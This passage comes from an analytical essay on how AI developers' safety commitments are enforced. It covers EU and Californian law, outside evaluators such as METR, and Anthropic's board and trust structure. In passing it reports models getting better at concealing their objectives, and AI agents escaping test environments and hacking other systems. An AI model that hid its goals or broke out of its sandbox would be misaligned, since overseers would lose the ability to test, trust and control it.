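Losses from waiting raise *G*, while secrecy and poor tests lower *q*. Verification may get harder. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes models becoming better at concealing their objectives and warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". AI developers' fates are also less closely tied than those of nuclear utilities. An accident at one developer could bring new rules for all of them, but it could also send that developer's customers to its rivals.

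Asilomar and INPO are famous partly because they worked, so they are as selective a sample as Challenger and the 737 MAX. Less successful norms get less attention. American doctors, for example, condemned advertising in their first national code of ethics in 1847. The profession could discipline members who advertised, but the Federal Trade Commission challenged the ban as a restraint on competition, and the Supreme Court left the commission's order against it in place in 1982. AI developers that agree to slow down could face a similar objection unless governments approve the agreement.

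### What binds AI developers now

The European Union can impose the largest fines. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. If that company gained $300 million from a breach, it would still expect to profit if the chance of the full fine were below 20%. The Commission can also demand documents, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies publish.

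It has no record of fines from which a company could estimate *q*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such testing. If they are right, the Commission has little power over accidents before release.

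California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. But a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in every ten or eleven minutes. Even if the state caught every violation, a fine of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably cost the company more than the fine. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

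Employees are the most likely to notice when a developer breaks a promise. The Californian law protects staff at large developers who assess or manage critical risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal acts but not of dangers that are legal.

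METR can detect things regulators may miss, but it can't fine anyone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

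Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, but the company had other reasons to make it, including its duty to inform investors. Disagreeing publicly with a respected evaluator hurts a developer's reputation somewhat and may deter some recruits, but the developer can end its arrangement with the evaluator. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend evaluators who don't depend on developers for money or access, and who publish their findings in full, as American air-crash investigators do.

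The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the weakest enforcement. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so outsiders would struggle to identify a breach, let alone punish one. The Call could still strengthen the expectation that companies warn one another, since a signatory that hid a serious incident would have to explain why it broke its promise.

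### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

A company's own directors can see more than any regulator and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement for choosing them, which divides power between five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
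| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect three of the seven directors |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

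Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders if the founders are united. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven decide how to cast the founders' votes. If no majority agrees, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It ends once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

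The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders choose three, so the founders can't choose a majority. But according to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in October 2026, the board's nominating committee has a check on one of the trust's seats. It can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote. If the employees sided with the founders, that director and the founders' three would have a four-to-three majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

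Because employees vote, the attitudes of recruits matter again. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. If the trust picked a director who wanted to delay a valuable model, many voters might hold shares that would lose value.

The trust also has less practical power than Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) suggests when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. According to the prospectus, as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can appoint directors who would stop a release, but they can't stop it themselves. Their influence also depends on filling the board seats they control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four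 seats was empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a falling share price gives them less reason to abandon caution. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Choosing their own successors could preserve the founders' standards for decades, or let those standards drift a little with each appointment. The four trustees in office in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body, but not one specialised in AI safety.

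It is also unclear how permanent the trust is. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the flotation, that a large enough majority of investors could end it. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share has no expiry date, but according to loops, the agreement governing the trust is private.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people it affects. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does less to force them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, which excludes members of the public whom a model endangers.

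OpenAI's experience shows that formal powers can fail under pressure. Its board used its legal right to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's investors had no vote over that board, so Anthropic's limits on investors' votes wouldn't rule out similar pressure. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did.

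### The case against heavy enforcement

Penalties meant to support a norm can make people less willing to follow it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

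The day care experiment suggests that a small penalty can be worse than none, though a larger fine might have worked, and day care is very different from AI development. This is a reason to worry about a $1 million maximum, because a developer that would have been ashamed to break its framework might come to treat the fine as a business expense.

Detailed rules can also lead people to focus on compliance instead of safety. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the nuclear industry had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe, and warned that a large enough body of rules could itself harm safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that standards in AI drift even while people follow the rules, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough.

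Legislation can also lock in a poor standard. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA but passed none, so the NIH could revise its guidelines as it learned more. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into law, biologists might have worked for years under restrictions that the evidence no longer justified. The tests that AI developers run today may become obsolete even faster, and a company legally required to run an obsolete test has less time to design a better one.

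Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A $10 million programme of tests and audits would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. California's law partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Having fewer competitors might make safety easier to enforce, but the public would then depend on a few companies, and employees who objected to their practices would have fewer other places to work.

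Punishing bad news discourages people from looking for it. If a developer faces a fine whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability, it has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually escape a penalty for it, and airlines learn from mistakes that caused no accident. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Regulators could be lenient with a company that reports a dangerous ability, and keep the large fines for one that hides it or never tested for it.
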